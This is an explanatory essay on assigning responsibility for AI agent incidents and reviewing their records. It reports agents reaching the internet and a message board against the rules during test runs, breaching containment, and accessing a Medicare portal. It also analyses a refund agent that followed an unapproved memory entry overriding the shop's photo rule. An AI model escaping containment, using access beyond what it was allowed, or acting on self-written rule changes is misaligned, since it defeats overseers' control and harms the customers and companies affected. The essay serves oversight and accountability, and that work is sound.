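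Deciding who inside the company should have acted is harder. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June had also noticed a message board, but the incident response leaders still didn't know about it in early July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. To assign responsibility fairly, a reviewer would need to know who saw each signal, whom they told, and who had the authority to stop a run, none of which is in an agent's transcript.

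Schneier asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. The law's central offences apply only to someone who accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly. Robert Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI's staff ran their agents in an environment meant to contain them and told them to use only a specified vulnerability. The records may therefore protect OpenAI from a criminal charge but still support a claim that it was careless.

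### Who answers for the refund

The refund is simpler, and the reviewer can settle it from the complete records by working backwards from the payment. The payment provider acted on a valid key belonging to the refund agent, which could pay up to 200 euros. The head of customer service had granted that limit on day 1, so the chain of authority for the amount is complete.

The missing photo traces back to entry 17, which run 119,412 relied on. Run 39,518 wrote that entry because a customer remarked that the shop had never asked her for photos. Under the shop's rules, only a manager could waive the photo, and the memory history shows that no manager had. The payment was therefore within the limit but broke the photo rule.

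| Party | What the records show | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Requester: the customer on day 120 | He asked for a refund, not for an exception | Nothing, unless his claim was false |
| Approver | Nobody; payments below the limit needed no approval | Nothing, because the post was empty |
| Named owner: head of customer service | She set the limit and received no notice of entry 17 | Checking the memory file, if that was part of her job |
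| Developer of the agent | The harness let the agent save new rules without approval | The main design fault |
| Developer of the model | In replays the model usually followed the entry | Little, unless it had promised that the model would question such entries |
| Deployer: the shop | It chose to run the agent this way | The outcome, towards the customer |

The customer deals only with the party in the last row. A shop can't tell him that its software is responsible instead. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

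The reviewer can use the other rows to work out who has to fix what. If an outside supplier built the harness, the shop may be able to recover money from it under their contract. If the shop's own programmers built it, they should add an approval step for memory entries that change a rule. The head of customer service is the only person named in the record, so she is the person to ask, but whether she was at fault depends on what she could see and change. She couldn't have read a thousand transcripts a day, and the shop had given her no alert and no list of new entries.

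If a separate payments agent had made the transfer, the table would gain a row but the answer would stay the same. The delegation record would show an order to pay 180 euros for order 7731, and the payments agent would have carried it out correctly. The payments agent's owner would be responsible only if that agent was also supposed to check for photos.

### Records that nobody reads

All of this assumes that somebody starts an inquiry. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company behind the agent learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event. For at least six weeks, a record of the access was useless because nobody who understood it had read it. The company then took another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. Better logs would not have shortened either delay.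 The company needed somebody to look at the records and a rule about whom to tell and how soon.

Records of Anthropic's test breaches also went unread until OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 old test runs, where it found the first three breaches. The search missed the January incident because those transcripts weren't on the list of runs. A reviewer should therefore check the list against an independent count, such as the bill for computing time, before anyone starts reading.

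Occasional spot checks would hardly have helped. If each of the first three incidents took place in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs had about a 2% chance of including at least one of them. Catching such incidents requires screening every run, which in practice means using AI. If a screening model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, Anthropic's staff would have had about 1,400 false alarms to review along with the three real cases. A small team could do that in a few weeks.

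Behaviour that has already happened once is also easier to search for. OpenAI says hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour when it later reviewed millions of old runs. A company that reads about someone else's incident should search its own archive for the same pattern that week.

The refund shop can be more selective, because it knows which events are rare and important. Flagging 1% of its runs would give it ten a day to read. An alert for every new memory entry would give it far less to read, since the file held only 38 entries after 119 days. With that alert, the head of customer service could have read entry 17 on the morning of day 41 and had 79 days to delete it before the agent paid.
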